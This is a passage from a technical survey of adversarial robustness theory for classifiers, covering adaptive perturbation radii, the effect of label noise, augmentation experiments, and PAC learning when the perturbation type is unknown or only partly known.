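The substitute can also change sharply when a single example is replaced. The earlier classifier, with boundaries at 1.1 and 5.95, has an empirical loss of about 36% on a sample of 500 that lacks the rare point. If an example at 5.9 replaces one of the others, the loss drops almost to zero, because the new example shrinks the ball around every input in $[6, 7]$. In an average of 500 separate losses, replacing one example can change the result by at most 0.2 percentage points. The usual error bars for a test score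 therefore do not apply here.

### A score that favours the nearest neighbour

A related measure from the year before, introduced in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020), has a similar bias. It lets the adversary move a data point anywhere within distance $\epsilon$, as long as the changed version stays in the original point's Voronoi cell. Cells of different points never overlap, so $\epsilon$ can grow without forcing a classifier to lose accuracy. When $\epsilon$ is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points, the cells impose no restriction and the measure is the usual fixed-radius one.

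Kim and colleagues prove that, as $\epsilon$ grows, the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gets the best possible score on its own training data, and any classifier that disagrees with it away from the cell borders scores lower. The score thus measures agreement with the nearest-neighbour rule. They define the score only for a fixed set of data points and do not consider how a classifier performs on new ones. They also consider replacing the unavailable Bayes classifier with a trained reference model, but object that the meaning of robustness would then depend on that model.

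Chowdhury and Urner's empirical loss is just as favourable to the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, though not to it alone. A point within half of $\rho_S(x_i, y_i)$ of an example $x_i$ is closer to $x_i$ than to any example with a different label. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier therefore has zero empirical loss on its training sample when $c$ is at most 1/2, whatever the labels are. An evaluator can learn about such a classifier only from examples outside its training sample.

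### Training on the expanded sample

The same balls can be used for training. Chowdhury and Urner draw $m$ random points from the ball around each example, give them the example's label, and train an ordinary learning method on the augmented data. They call this adaptive robust data augmentation. It takes little computation, and it works with any classifier because it changes only the training data. The farther an example is from the other class, the wider the area over which its label is spread.

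One worry is that made-up training points might spoil the accuracy of a method that would otherwise converge. Chowdhury and Urner prove that this does not happen to the 1-nearest-neighbour method when the input determines the label. Let the inputs lie in the cube $[0, 1]^d$, and let $r$ be the largest radius whose margin rate is at most $\epsilon$, so that at most a share $\epsilon$ of the data lies within $r$ of the ideal boundary. With $c = 1/2$, the method's ordinary error is at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, once

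$$n \ge \frac{1}{e\,\epsilon\,\delta} \left( \frac{3\sqrt d}{r} \right)^{d},$$

where $e \approx 2.718$.

The proof divides the cube into $(3\sqrt d / r)^d$ cubic cells of diameter $r/3$. An input $x$ can get the wrong label in two ways, and the proof bounds how often each happens. The first is that the cell of $x$ contains no examples. A cell with probability $p$ stays empty with probability at most $e^{-pn}$, so it adds at most $p\,e^{-pn} \le 1/(en)$ to the expected share of data in empty cells. Summing over all cells and applying Markov's inequality shows that, at the stated sample size, the share of data in empty cells exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$.

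In the second, the cell contains an example $x_i$, which is at most $r/3$ away from $x$. If some example in the cell has the wrong label for $x$, the ideal boundary must pass within $r$ of $x$. Otherwise $x_i$ has the right label, and the mistake comes from the ball of an example $x_j$ outside the cell. Let $\rho$ be the radius of that ball and $z$ its closest point to $x$. Since $x$ is at least as close to $z$ as to $x_i$, the distance from $x$ to $z$ is at most $r/3$, and $z$ is at most $2r/3$ from $x_i$. The choice $c = 1/2$ now matters, because it makes the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$ at least $2\rho$:

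$$2\rho \le \|x_i - x_j\| \le \|x_i - z\| + \|z - x_j\| \le \tfrac{2r}{3} + \rho .$$

So $\rho$ is at most $2r/3$, and $x$ is at most $r/3 + 2r/3 = r$ away from $x_j$, which has the opposite label. In either case, $x$ lies within $r$ of the boundary, and at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data lies that close.

The two shares add up to $2\epsilon$, so to give the error in the theorem, the formula needs $\epsilon/2$ in place of $\epsilon$, including in the choice of $r$. The claim that the proof covers augmentation with any number of random points also has a gap. The proof works for full balls, and for random points if the original examples stay in the training set. If only the random points remain, as in the formal definition, the closest one with the right label may be much farther from $x$ than $r/3$. The experiments appear to have kept the originals, because 1,000 examples with four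 new points each became 5,000.

For the three intervals, scaled to fit into $[0, 1]$, a tolerance of 5% allows $r = 0.17$ on the original scale. With $\delta$ also at 5%, the formula requires about 18,000 examples to guarantee an error of at most 10%. For plain nearest neighbours, the same argument can use cells of diameter $r$, so it needs a third as many examples. In $d$ dimensions, the two sample sizes differ by a factor of $3^d$. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, the formula requires more than $10^{6800}$ examples at $r = 1$.

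The theorem shows that the augmentation eventually does not increase ordinary error, but it does not show that the augmentation makes a classifier more robust. Chowdhury and Urner conjecture that every method that is consistent for ordinary loss remains so under their augmentation with $c$ up to 1/2.

### What wrong labels do to the radius

The restriction to deterministic labels is necessary, because 1-nearest neighbour is not consistent without it. Wang and colleagues cite the classical result that the accuracy of 1-nearest neighbour tends to $1 - 2R^*(1 - R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the error of the Bayes classifier. If 20% of labels are wrong, this limit is 68%, while the Bayes classifier reaches 80%. The proof also fails, because a wrong label in the same cell no longer shows that the ideal boundary is nearby.

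Label noise makes the estimated radius even less accurate. Suppose someone flips 20% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 from the three intervals. About 357 of the examples lie in $[6, 7]$, and about 71 of those now have a negative label. For a correctly labelled input in this interval, the closest negative example is on average 0.007 away. With $c = 1/2$, the estimated radius is about 0.0035, although the correct one is at least 2.

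More data makes this worse because flipped labels fill the interval more densely. With 100,000 examples, the average radius falls to 0.000035. The estimate shrinks more slowly when the data has many dimensions, because examples lie farther apart, but it still approaches zero instead of the correct value. Although the radius is too large when the sample misses a rare example, a single mistaken label makes it too small for everything nearby.

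The empirical loss then no longer distinguishes good classifiers from bad ones. The classifier with its boundary at 4 scores about 20% because it disagrees with every flipped label. The one with its boundary at 5.95 also scores about 20%, because the balls around correctly labelled inputs are too small to reveal how close the boundary is. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier scores zero because it reproduces every flipped label, so choosing the classifier with the lowest empirical loss would select the least robust of the three.

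Wang and colleagues had already shown how fragile that choice is. For any fixed number of neighbours, they prove that the distance to the nearest change of label shrinks to zero as the sample grows, at every input where both labels have positive probability. (Their proof assumes that the data have a density and that the label probabilities vary continuously.) Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, extend the point to every classifier that fits all its training labels, whatever the training method. Suppose $N$ balls of radius $\rho/2$ cover the support, and each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, here a constant noise rate. Once the sample size reaches

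$$\frac{8N}{\eta} \ln \frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability $1 - \delta$ at least a quarter of all inputs have a point within $\rho$ that the classifier labels wrongly.

On the three intervals with $\rho = 0.1$, 28 balls are enough, and at 20% noise and $\delta = 0.05$ the formula gives about 7,900 examples. But the damage starts with far fewer, since with 1,000 examples a typical input has about 14 flipped labels within 0.1 of it. The theorem is even looser for images. Paleka and Sanyal calculate that it would take more than $10^{784}$ examples for the theorem to explain an effect that is visible on MNIST with 50,000. They also prove that the required sample size can't be made much smaller and still work for every distribution and classifier, so the effect on real networks must depend on the data or on how networks learn.

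Their experiments suggest that errors by human labellers do less harm than the same rate of random flips. The calculation for 20% random flips may therefore be too pessimistic for human-labelled datasets. But the estimated radius at an image depends on one other image, so one wrong label nearby is enough to ruin it.

Cleaning the labels before measuring distances would help. Wang and colleagues use a similar filter to protect 1-nearest neighbour at a fixed radius. They use a vote among many neighbours to find the examples whose labels they can trust, keep those whose surroundings agree, and remove as few of the others as they need to separate the classes. On the three intervals with 20% noise, a vote among the 41 closest examples would be right at all 1,000 inputs about 99% of the time, and deleting every example that disagrees with the vote would bring the radii in $[6, 7]$ back to about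 2.

The same filter would delete a genuine negative example at 5.9, since nearly all its closest neighbours are positive. If labels are deterministic, that single example proves that the ideal boundary is at 5.95, but if some labels are wrong, it could be a mistake. The evaluator therefore has to assume something about the label noise before using the sample to determine the radius.

### Experiments with small networks

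Chowdhury and Urner tested the augmentation on neural networks, to which their theorem does not apply. They drew 1,000 training examples from each of five shapes in the plane, in which both classes lie on thin curves. The networks had two hidden layers of ten ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without augmentation, the networks' boundaries often ran close to the curves, because the training data included no points off the curves to keep the boundaries farther away.

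They then added four random points from a ball around each example, with a radius that was either the same for every example or two thirds of the distance to the closest example with a different label. They ran the same comparison on six datasets from the public UCI repository, after scaling each feature to lie between 0 and 1. To test for adaptive robustness, they drew ten random points from a ball around each input, with a radius of half the distance to the closest example with a different label. An input counted as a failure if the network mislabelled it or gave any of the ten points a different label.

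The table gives both losses in percent. For the fixed radius, it shows the best result for each loss among the radii tested, with the radius in brackets where a single one was best.

| Dataset | Adaptive loss: no augmentation | Adaptive loss: best fixed radius | Adaptive loss: adaptive radius | Ordinary error: no augmentation | Ordinary error: best fixed radius | Ordinary error: adaptive radius |
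|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sines | 28.8 | 16.9 (0.1) | 14.0 | 10.4 | 7.1 (0.1) | 3.8 |
| S-figure | 35.2 | 4.3 (0.5) | 3.9 | 4.4 | 1.6 (0.1) | 1.7 |
| NNN | 38.4 | 19.7 (1) | 9.0 | 21.2 | 9.5 (1) | 4.0 |
| Circles | 44.8 | 17.8 (2) | 25.4 | 1.3 | 0 (0.5) | 0 |
| Boxes | 34.3 | 22.3 (1) | 20.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Iris | 9.6 | 7.8 (0.1) | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Breast Cancer | 13.5 | 6.9 (2) | 7.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
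| Bank Note Authentication | 8.0 | 4.8 (0.1) | 1.7 | 0 | 0 (0.1) | 0 |
| Heart Disease | 34.7 | 37.9 (0.1) | 36.0 | 16.3 | 20.9 | 14.0 |
| Immunotherapy | 26.3 | 23.3 (1) | 17.4 | 18.5 | 11.1 (0.1) | 7.4 |
| Parkinsons | 14.2 | 15.4 (0.5) | 16.3 | 6.8 | 6.8 (0.5) | 5.1 |

The adaptive radius had or tied for the lowest ordinary error on ten of the eleven datasets. The exception was the S-figure, where a fixed radius of 0.1 did slightly better, although Chowdhury and Urner write that their method always ranked first on the synthetic shapes. These results are decent evidence that the augmentation does not reduce accuracy.

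The evidence on robustness is weaker. The adaptive radius had the lowest adaptive robust loss on six datasets: four of the shapes, Bank Note Authentication and Immunotherapy. On Heart Disease and Parkinsons, the network without augmentation had a lower loss. Subtracting the ordinary error from the adaptive robust loss gives the share of inputs that a network labels correctly but not robustly. On Parkinsons, the adaptive radius made the network more accurate but less robust, as this share rose from about 7% without augmentation to 11%.

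The differences on the UCI datasets are so small that they could easily be due to chance. The error rates are consistent with test sets of 27 examples for Immunotherapy, 43 for Heart Disease and 59 for Parkinsons. The adaptive radius therefore led to three mistakes instead of four on Parkinsons, and six instead of seven on Heart Disease.

The comparison favours the fixed radius in one respect, because the best radius was chosen after the test results were known. No single radius was best everywhere, and on the shapes the best one ranged from 0.1 to 2, so Chowdhury and Urner reasonably conclude that the adaptive version can save a search for the radius. The comparison also favours the adaptive radius, because its training balls have the same shape as the test balls and are a third larger, while the fixed radii came from a coarse list of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and, for some shapes, larger values. A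 search between 0.1 and 0.5 might have found a better fixed radius.

### Ten random points are a weak attack

An adversary looks for the worst point in a ball, but the test tries only ten random points, so all the adaptive losses in the table are probably too low. Suppose, in two dimensions, that a straight decision boundary crosses the ball halfway between its centre and its edge. Then 20% of the ball lies beyond the boundary, and ten random points all miss that part 11% of the time. If the boundary is nine tenths of the way to the edge, only 1.9% of the ball lies beyond it, and all ten points miss that part 83% of the time.

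The part of the ball beyond the boundary shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows. In 30 dimensions, a boundary halfway from the center to the edge cuts off only 0.15% of the ball, so ten random points all miss that part more than 98% of the time. A network can therefore pass the test at an input even when an attacker could change its prediction by going only half as far as the test allows.

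In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that for a locally flat boundary, the chance that a random change crosses it becomes exponentially small as the dimension grows. They also tested networks that tell two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart. A gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each image where the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random changes and compared their size with that of the smallest successful attack they had found. Random changes up to twice that size altered the label of only 0.17% of these images, compared with 2.6% for changes up to five times the size and 41% for changes up to ten times.

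An evaluator could estimate the empirical loss more accurately by replacing the random points with an adversarial attack confined to each example's ball. The augmentation also suffers from relying on random points. Four of them cover a disc in the plane fairly well, but in a space with thousands of dimensions they leave almost every direction untested. When Sutton and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images during training, even large amounts did little to protect the networks against attacks, and accuracy fell considerably.

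## What can be learned when the correct perturbation type is unknown?

The adaptive region depends on a distribution that the learner never fully sees. In another line of theory, the perturbation type is a property of the adversary, and the learner may know it only partly or not at all. The goal there is to determine what the learner can still guarantee.

This theory compares the learner with the best classifier in a hypothesis class, a set of classifiers fixed in advance, such as all neural networks of a given design. A simple example of a hypothesis class is the set of thresholds on a line, each of which labels numbers up to some point $t$ positive and larger numbers negative.

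The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold labels the smaller of two points negative and the larger one positive. The Littlestone dimension is defined by a guessing game. An opponent presents points one at a time, the learner guesses each label, and the opponent then announces the correct one. Some classifier in the class must agree with all the announced labels. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that the opponent can force on the best learner. It is infinite for thresholds, because the opponent can always pick a point between the known positive and negative points and declare the learner's guess wrong.

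Learning is realizable if some classifier in the class has zero robust loss under the true perturbation type $U^*$, which rules out label noise. Agnostic learning makes no such assumption. In both cases, the learner must turn a sample into a classifier $\hat h$ that satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$L^{U^*}(\hat h) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal H} L^{U^*}(h) + \epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the hypothesis class and $L^{U^*}$ is the expected robust loss under the true type.

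### What a known type costs

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that a learner given the perturbation type can learn any class with finite VC dimension $v$. The obvious method, choosing the classifier in the class with the lowest robust loss on the sample, can fail even when $v = 1$, so their learner combines several classifiers by majority vote. Their bound on the number of examples needed could grow exponentially with $v$.

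Two papers from 2026 removed the exponential growth. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, did so for realizable learning, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, obtained the best possible rates for both settings. The number of examples is of order

$$\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} \text{ for realizable learning}, \qquad \frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \text{ for agnostic learning}.$$

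These are the same rates as for learning without an adversary, so in the worst case over distributions, robustness to a known perturbation type requires at most a constant factor more data.

In the realizable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a robust classifier on every subset of the sample and take a majority vote. To bound the error, they leave out one example at a time and suppose that the vote of the classifiers trained without it mislabels $z$, an admissible version of that example. At least half of those classifiers are then wrong at $z$, while every classifier trained with the example is right there. An error at $z$ therefore shows that the classifier was trained without the example. A class with VC dimension $v$ can produce too few patterns of errors for this to happen with many examples at once, and a counting argument shows that the vote can fail on at most $60v$ of the left-out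 examples.

### What a wholly unknown type costs

If the learner knows nothing about the perturbation type, a sample is not enough to learn a robust classifier, because unaltered examples do not show how an adversary can change them. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro therefore give the learner a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either certifies that the classifier is robustly correct on that example or returns an admissible perturbation of it that the classifier mislabels.

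The simplest method queries the oracle about each training example. Whenever the oracle returns a changed input that the classifier mislabels, the method passes that input, with the correct label, to a learner designed for the guessing game. It repeats this until the oracle finds no mistakes in a full pass through the examples. In the realizable case, the learner needs at most $M$ corrections for a class with Littlestone dimension $M$, so a sample of $m$ examples takes about $mM$ queries. The sample size is of order $(M + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon$.

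With a more elaborate method, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on $M$, but the number of queries is still proportional to $M$. The original bound on the number of queries was also exponential in the VC dimension and in the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension after points and classifiers swap roles. Montasser shows that bagging makes the bound polynomial in both.

The dependence on $M$ is harder to avoid. For a class of $n$ thresholds, some perturbation types require at least $\frac12 \log_2(n - 1)$ queries even if the learner knows the data distribution exactly. The proof builds one type for each threshold and picks one at random, which the learner must identify. With infinitely many thresholds, no finite number of queries is enough. So even thresholds on a line, which are among the easiest classes to learn when the type is known, cannot be learned when it is wholly unknown.

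The oracle is also a strong assumption, because whoever builds it must specify the perturbation type inside it. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* acknowledges that a perfect attack is generally intractable even for simple types. Real attack programs miss some successful changes. For an imperfect attacker that does not adapt over time, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro can guarantee only that that particular attacker will rarely succeed.

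### Candidate types that can be ordered

Lechner and colleagues study the cases in between. Their learner is given a list of candidate types, possibly infinite, that is guaranteed to include the true one. For example, an engineer may be sure that the adversary can move each input within a Euclidean ball but not know the radius.

They order the candidates by the demands that these make on the hypothesis class. A type $U_1$ is at most as large as $U_2$ if each classifier's margin area under $U_1$ lies inside its margin area under $U_2$, that is, if

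$$\{x : h(z) \ne h(x) \text{ for some } z \in U_1(x)\} \subseteq \{x : h(z) \ne h(x) \text{ for some } z \in U_2(x)\}$$

for every $h$ in the hypothesis class. A list is totally ordered if any two of its types compare in this way.

If $U_1(x)$ is contained in $U_2(x)$ at every input $x$, then $U_1$ is no larger than $U_2$ for any hypothesis class, so balls of different radii under one norm are always ordered. Two perturbation types can also be equivalent for one class and different for another. A threshold classifier changes its label somewhere within distance 1 of $x$ exactly when its label at $x - 1$ or $x + 1$ differs from its label at $x$, so an adversary who can only move $x$ by exactly 1 is as dangerous to thresholds as one who can move it any distance up to 1.

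The radius may vary from input to input within each type. If the learner knows everything about the radii except their overall scale, the candidates are still ordered.

For a totally ordered list, Lechner and colleagues prove that realizable learning is possible from a sample alone, with a number of examples of order

$$\frac{v\, 2^v \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} .$$

The learner looks for the largest candidate type under which some classifier in the class has zero robust loss on the sample. The true type also allows zero loss, so the type that the learner finds is at least as large. A classifier that withstands the larger type on the sample withstands the true one too. (A largest type may not exist, but they show how to add suitable limits to the class without raising its VC dimension.)

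Suppose the classifiers are thresholds, and each candidate perturbation type surrounds every input with a ball of the same radius. If the sample's largest positive input is 1 and its smallest negative input is 3, the largest feasible radius is 1, which puts the boundary at 2. If the true radius is only 0.3, any boundary between 1.3 and 2.7 classifies the sample robustly, so aiming for the larger radius does no harm. For thresholds, choosing the largest feasible radius gives the same boundary as applying the nearest-support rule to the sample.

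This agreement doesn't hold when the data needs different radii in different places. For the three intervals from earlier, a suitable class contains the classifiers that are negative between two boundaries and positive elsewhere. The two intervals that are close together limit a shared radius to about 0.1, so the learner must put one boundary near 1.1 but may put the other anywhere between about 2.1 and 5.9.

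The factor $2^v$ in the bound is probably unnecessary. It comes from the 2019 proof technique that Lechner and colleagues adapted. Hanneke and Shaeiri's argument for a known type requires every classifier trained with an example to be correct on all admissible versions of that example. Training with the largest feasible type ensures this for the true type as well, so the same counting should give a bound of order $(v + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon$ for ordered lists.

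### Why zero loss has to be possible

Aiming for the largest type can do harm when no classifier has zero robust loss under the true type. Lechner and colleagues show this with three points, A, B and C. A quarter of the data are at A with a positive label, three quarters are at C with a negative label, and B never occurs. The adversary can turn A into B under the smaller type, and either A or C into B under the larger type. The hypothesis class has two classifiers, which both label A and C correctly and differ only in their label for B.

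| Label for B | Robust loss under the smaller type | Robust loss under the larger type |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 75% |
| Negative | 25% | 25% |

The two types are ordered, and each has a different best classifier. Every sample consists only of positive examples at A and negative ones at C, whichever type is true, so more data does not help. A learner who labels B positive may have a loss 50 percentage points above the best possible, and one who labels it negative may be 25 points above. If the problem were realizable, the learner could rule out the larger type, because no classifier has zero loss under it.

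B is a point outside the support. The nearest-support rule would label it using its distances to A and C, without any information about the adversary.

In this example, a single query to a perfect attack oracle is enough to identify the correct perturbation type. The learner submits the classifier that labels B positive and asks about C. If the oracle returns B, the larger type is correct, and if it certifies the classifier, the smaller type is correct.

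Lechner and colleagues extend this to agnostic learning with any ordered list of candidate types. The learner considers every subset of the sample that some classifier can fit with zero robust loss under at least one candidate type. For each subset, it finds the largest such type and a matching classifier, then sorts the subsets by type. The oracle certifies this classifier on the whole subset exactly when the true type is no larger than the subset's type, so a binary search can find the smallest type on the sorted list that is at least as large as the true one. The learner keeps the biggest subset whose type is at least that large and trains on it as in the realizable case.

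A sample of $m$ examples has at most $2^m$ subsets, so the search takes about $m$ steps. Each step needs at most $m$ queries, for a total of order $m^2$, where $m$ is of order $v\,2^v \log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$. The number of queries no longer depends on the Littlestone dimension, so thresholds are learnable. The procedure is far from practical because, although 1,000 examples require only about a million queries, the learner would also have to sort up to $2^{1000}$ subsets.

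### Several ordered families

If the engineer does not know the norm either, the candidates are no longer ordered. A ball in one norm may contain some points that a ball in another norm leaves out, and the reverse. Balls under the $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms form four ordered families, one per norm. (The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many values change, and the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes.)

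For $k$ such families in the realizable case, Lechner and colleagues train one classifier per family as if the true type belonged to it. At least one of the $k$ classifiers then has a robust loss of at most $\epsilon$ under the true type. A voting method from *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* combines them with the help of the oracle, and the result has a robust loss of at most $3\epsilon$. This second stage needs a number of queries of order

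$$\left(\frac{\log k \log(1/\epsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right)^2 .$$

With only four candidates, it would take far fewer queries to ask the oracle about each classifier on fresh examples and keep the one that fails least often. This takes on the order of $k \log(k/\delta)/\epsilon$ queries. For $k = 4$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that is about 350 queries, compared with about 8 million for the voting method, ignoring constant factors in both. The voting method is better only when the number of families is very large.

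*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) drops both the oracle and the assumption that data come from a fixed distribution. In each round, the learner receives an altered input, predicts its label, and then sees the original input and its true label. If a learner that knows the perturbation type would make at most $M$ mistakes, one that knows only that the type is among $N$ candidates can keep its mistakes to about $(M + 1)\log_2 N$.

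The learner runs one predictor for each candidate perturbation type, follows the majority, and discards every predictor that errs. Each mistake by the majority removes at least half of the remaining predictors, so with $N$ candidates the learner makes at most about $\log_2 N$ mistakes before none are left, or about 10 for 1,000 candidates. It then starts again with all of them. The predictor for the correct type errs at most $M$ times, so there are at most $M$ restarts. The result covers only finite lists, and Ashkezari leaves infinite families with some structure as an open question.

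### Different radii on the two sides of zero

Even a learner who has the oracle can fail when the perturbation radius varies by region. Lechner and colleagues place half the data at −3 with a positive label and half at 3 with a negative label, and use thresholds as the hypothesis class. The adversary can move inputs at or below 0 by less than $a$ and inputs above 0 by less than $b$. The learner knows this rule but not the values of $a$ and $b$.

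Altered versions of −3 reach up to $a - 3$, and altered versions of 3 reach down to $3 - b$. A boundary $t$ therefore has zero robust loss if

$$a - 3 \le t \le 3 - b .$$

Such a boundary exists whenever $a + b \le 6$. If $a + b = 6$, the only one is $t = a - 3$, so the boundary must be at 2 when $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, and at −2 when $a = 1$ and $b = 5$. A boundary that is right for one pair with $a + b = 6$ fails on half of the data for every other such pair.

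The sample contains only copies of −3 and 3, so it gives no information about $a$ and $b$. The oracle shows whether a proposed boundary is too far to the left or right, which lets the learner narrow down the correct boundary. But after any finite number of queries, an interval of possible values may remain. Only one value in that interval is correct, and any other has a robust loss of 1/2. The opponent in the guessing game exploits thresholds in the same way.

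The distribution-based definitions determine the boundary in this example. The points closer to −3 than to 3 are those below 0, so the nearest-support Bayes classifier has its boundary at 0. Its constant-label balls at both inputs have radius 3, so $a = b = 3$. The neighborhood preserving regions are the points below 0 and the points above 0, which gives the same boundary.

The distribution-based definitions specify which changes a classifier ought to ignore, and they treat the two classes evenly because the metric does. Lechner and colleagues instead ask whether a classifier withstands the changes that a particular adversary can make. If that adversary can move −3 by almost 5 and 3 by almost 1, the boundary at 0 fails on half of the data, although it is ideal under both founding definitions. Anyone who uses the distribution-based definitions is therefore either assuming that the threat is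 symmetric or choosing to judge robustness as if it were.

### Letting the classifier abstain

Lechner and colleagues avoid the impossibility by allowing a third output, abstention. Their adversarial abstention loss is 1 if the classifier mislabels the original input, abstains on it, or mislabels some admissible altered version of it. Abstaining on an altered input adds no loss, because refusing to classify a manipulated input is treated as a correct response.

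In the example, the learner trains two threshold classifiers. It trains the first as if only inputs up to 0 can move, which puts the boundary as far from −3 as possible, right beside 3. It trains the second as if only inputs above 0 can move, which puts the boundary right beside −3. The combined classifier outputs a label where the two agree and abstains elsewhere. It labels −3 positive and 3 negative and abstains on everything between them.

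Its abstention loss is zero for all $a$ and $b$ with $a + b \le 6$, because no admissible change moves an input across the gap. The learner needs neither the oracle nor an estimate of the radii. But the adversary can make the classifier abstain with even a tiny change, such as moving −3 to −2.99. If a spam filter passes a message to a person whenever it abstains, a sender could create a lot of work for that person without increasing the loss.

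The same idea works for $k$ ordered families in the realizable case. The learner trains one classifier per family and outputs a label only where all $k$ agree. One of them is robust to the true perturbation type, so on most inputs no admissible change makes the combined classifier output a wrong label. The remaining risk is that it abstains on unaltered inputs. If each classifier has an error of at most $\epsilon/(2k^2 + 1)$, any two disagree on at most twice that fraction of the data. There are fewer than $k^2$ pairs, so the total loss stays below $\epsilon$.

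For some classes, the learner needs no list of candidate perturbation types. It outputs a label only if every classifier in the class that fits the unaltered sample agrees on it. In the realizable case, one of these classifiers is robustly correct under the true type, whatever that type is. The learner either agrees with that classifier or abstains, so it never mislabels an altered input.

Abstentions on unaltered inputs are again the only cost, and the disagreement coefficient $\theta$ limits them. Take all classifiers in the class that differ from the best one on at most a share $r$ of the data, and measure the share of inputs on which any of them disagree. The coefficient is the largest ratio of that share to $r$, over all $r$ between 0 and 1. Lechner and colleagues prove that if $\theta$ is bounded over all distributions, a number of examples of order

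$$\frac{\theta^2 \left(v + \log(1/\delta)\right)}{\epsilon^2}$$

is enough for every perturbation type.

For thresholds, $\theta$ is at most 2, because a classifier within $r$ of the best one has a boundary separated from the best one's by at most a share $r$ of the data, on either side. But the condition fails for linear classifiers in the plane. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and are all negative. A straight line can separate any new point on the circle from all the sampled ones, so some linear classifier that fits the sample labels the new point positive. The learner therefore abstains on practically every new input, however large the sample.

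### Regions with their own radii

In the supplement, Lechner and colleagues generalise the example to radii that vary across the input space, citing both founding papers as motivation. They divide a line into $k$ known regions, and the adversary can move an input in region $i$ by up to an unknown radius $a_i$. In general, the resulting perturbation types do not form a finite number of ordered families, so the earlier theorems do not apply.

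For each region, the learner finds the largest radius that the sample allows when inputs in all other regions stay fixed, and a classifier that achieves it. As before, the combined classifier outputs a label only where all $k$ agree. In the realizable case, each $a_i$ is at most the radius found for region $i$. The abstention loss is at most $\epsilon$ if the number of examples is of order

$$\frac{k^2 (2k^2 + 1)^2 \left(d + \log(k/\delta)\right)}{\epsilon^2},$$

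where $d$ bounds the VC dimensions of the class and of the sets of examples on which its classifiers fail robustly.

To apply this to the three intervals, we divide the line at 3. In the left region, the closest pair limits the radius to 0.1. In the right region, the input 6 can move almost to 2, so its radius is about 4. The learner can then protect 6 against large changes despite the close pair on the left, but it may have to abstain on much of the gap between 2 and 6.

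This is the closest the theory of uncertain types comes to adaptive robustness, but someone still has to draw the regions before seeing the data. All inputs in a region also share a radius, whereas the adaptive radius changes continuously. Finer regions would approximate the adaptive radius better, but the required sample size grows roughly with the sixth power of $k$. Going from two regions to ten multiplies it by more than 12,000.

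An alternative is to learn the perturbation type from examples of altered inputs, as *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) does for images.

### Tolerance for an imprecise radius

Sometimes the learner knows the type apart from its exact size. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, argue that people often believe small changes should not matter without knowing precisely what "small" means. It then makes little sense to insist on the best possible loss at one exact radius. They evaluate the learner at radius $r$ but compare it with the best loss at a slightly larger radius:

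$$L^{r}(\hat h) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal H} L^{(1 + \gamma) r}(h) + \epsilon .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the tolerance. With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the learner must withstand changes of size up to 1 about as well as the best classifier in the class withstands changes of size up to 1.1.

This slack permits simple methods. In the realizable version of the method in Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, the learner picks the classifier in the class with the lowest robust loss on the sample at the larger radius. It then relabels every point with the majority label in a ball of radius $\gamma r$ around it. Suppose the new classifier mislabels a point $z$ within $r$ of an input $x$. At least half of the small ball around $z$ must have had the wrong label before, and that ball lies inside the larger ball around $x$. In $d$ dimensions,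 the wrong part therefore fills at least a share

$$\frac12 \left(\frac{\gamma}{1 + \gamma}\right)^d$$

of the larger ball. Errors at isolated points no longer matter, so it is enough to consider finitely many test points in each ball, and standard learning theory then applies.

The share is tiny in high dimensions, but it affects the bound on the number of examples only through its logarithm. The bound is of order $v\,(\log v + d \log(1 + 1/\gamma))/\epsilon$, up to smaller terms. The relabelling step can produce a classifier outside the hypothesis class. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that a learner cannot avoid this in general, because even with tolerance there are classes with VC dimension 1 for which no learner restricted to the class succeeds.

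Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, extend tolerance from equal balls to regions of any shape, which may differ from input to input. They enlarge each region by a fixed distance $\gamma$ rather than by a factor. If every point lies in some ball that the classifier labels uniformly, a variant of the obvious method works and returns a classifier from the class. They also show that, without tolerance, every learner restricted to the class fails for some regions, even when the class is linear classifiers whose boundaries pass within a set distance of the origin. Those regions are contrived. The positive result would cover bounded adaptive regions if somebody could supply them.

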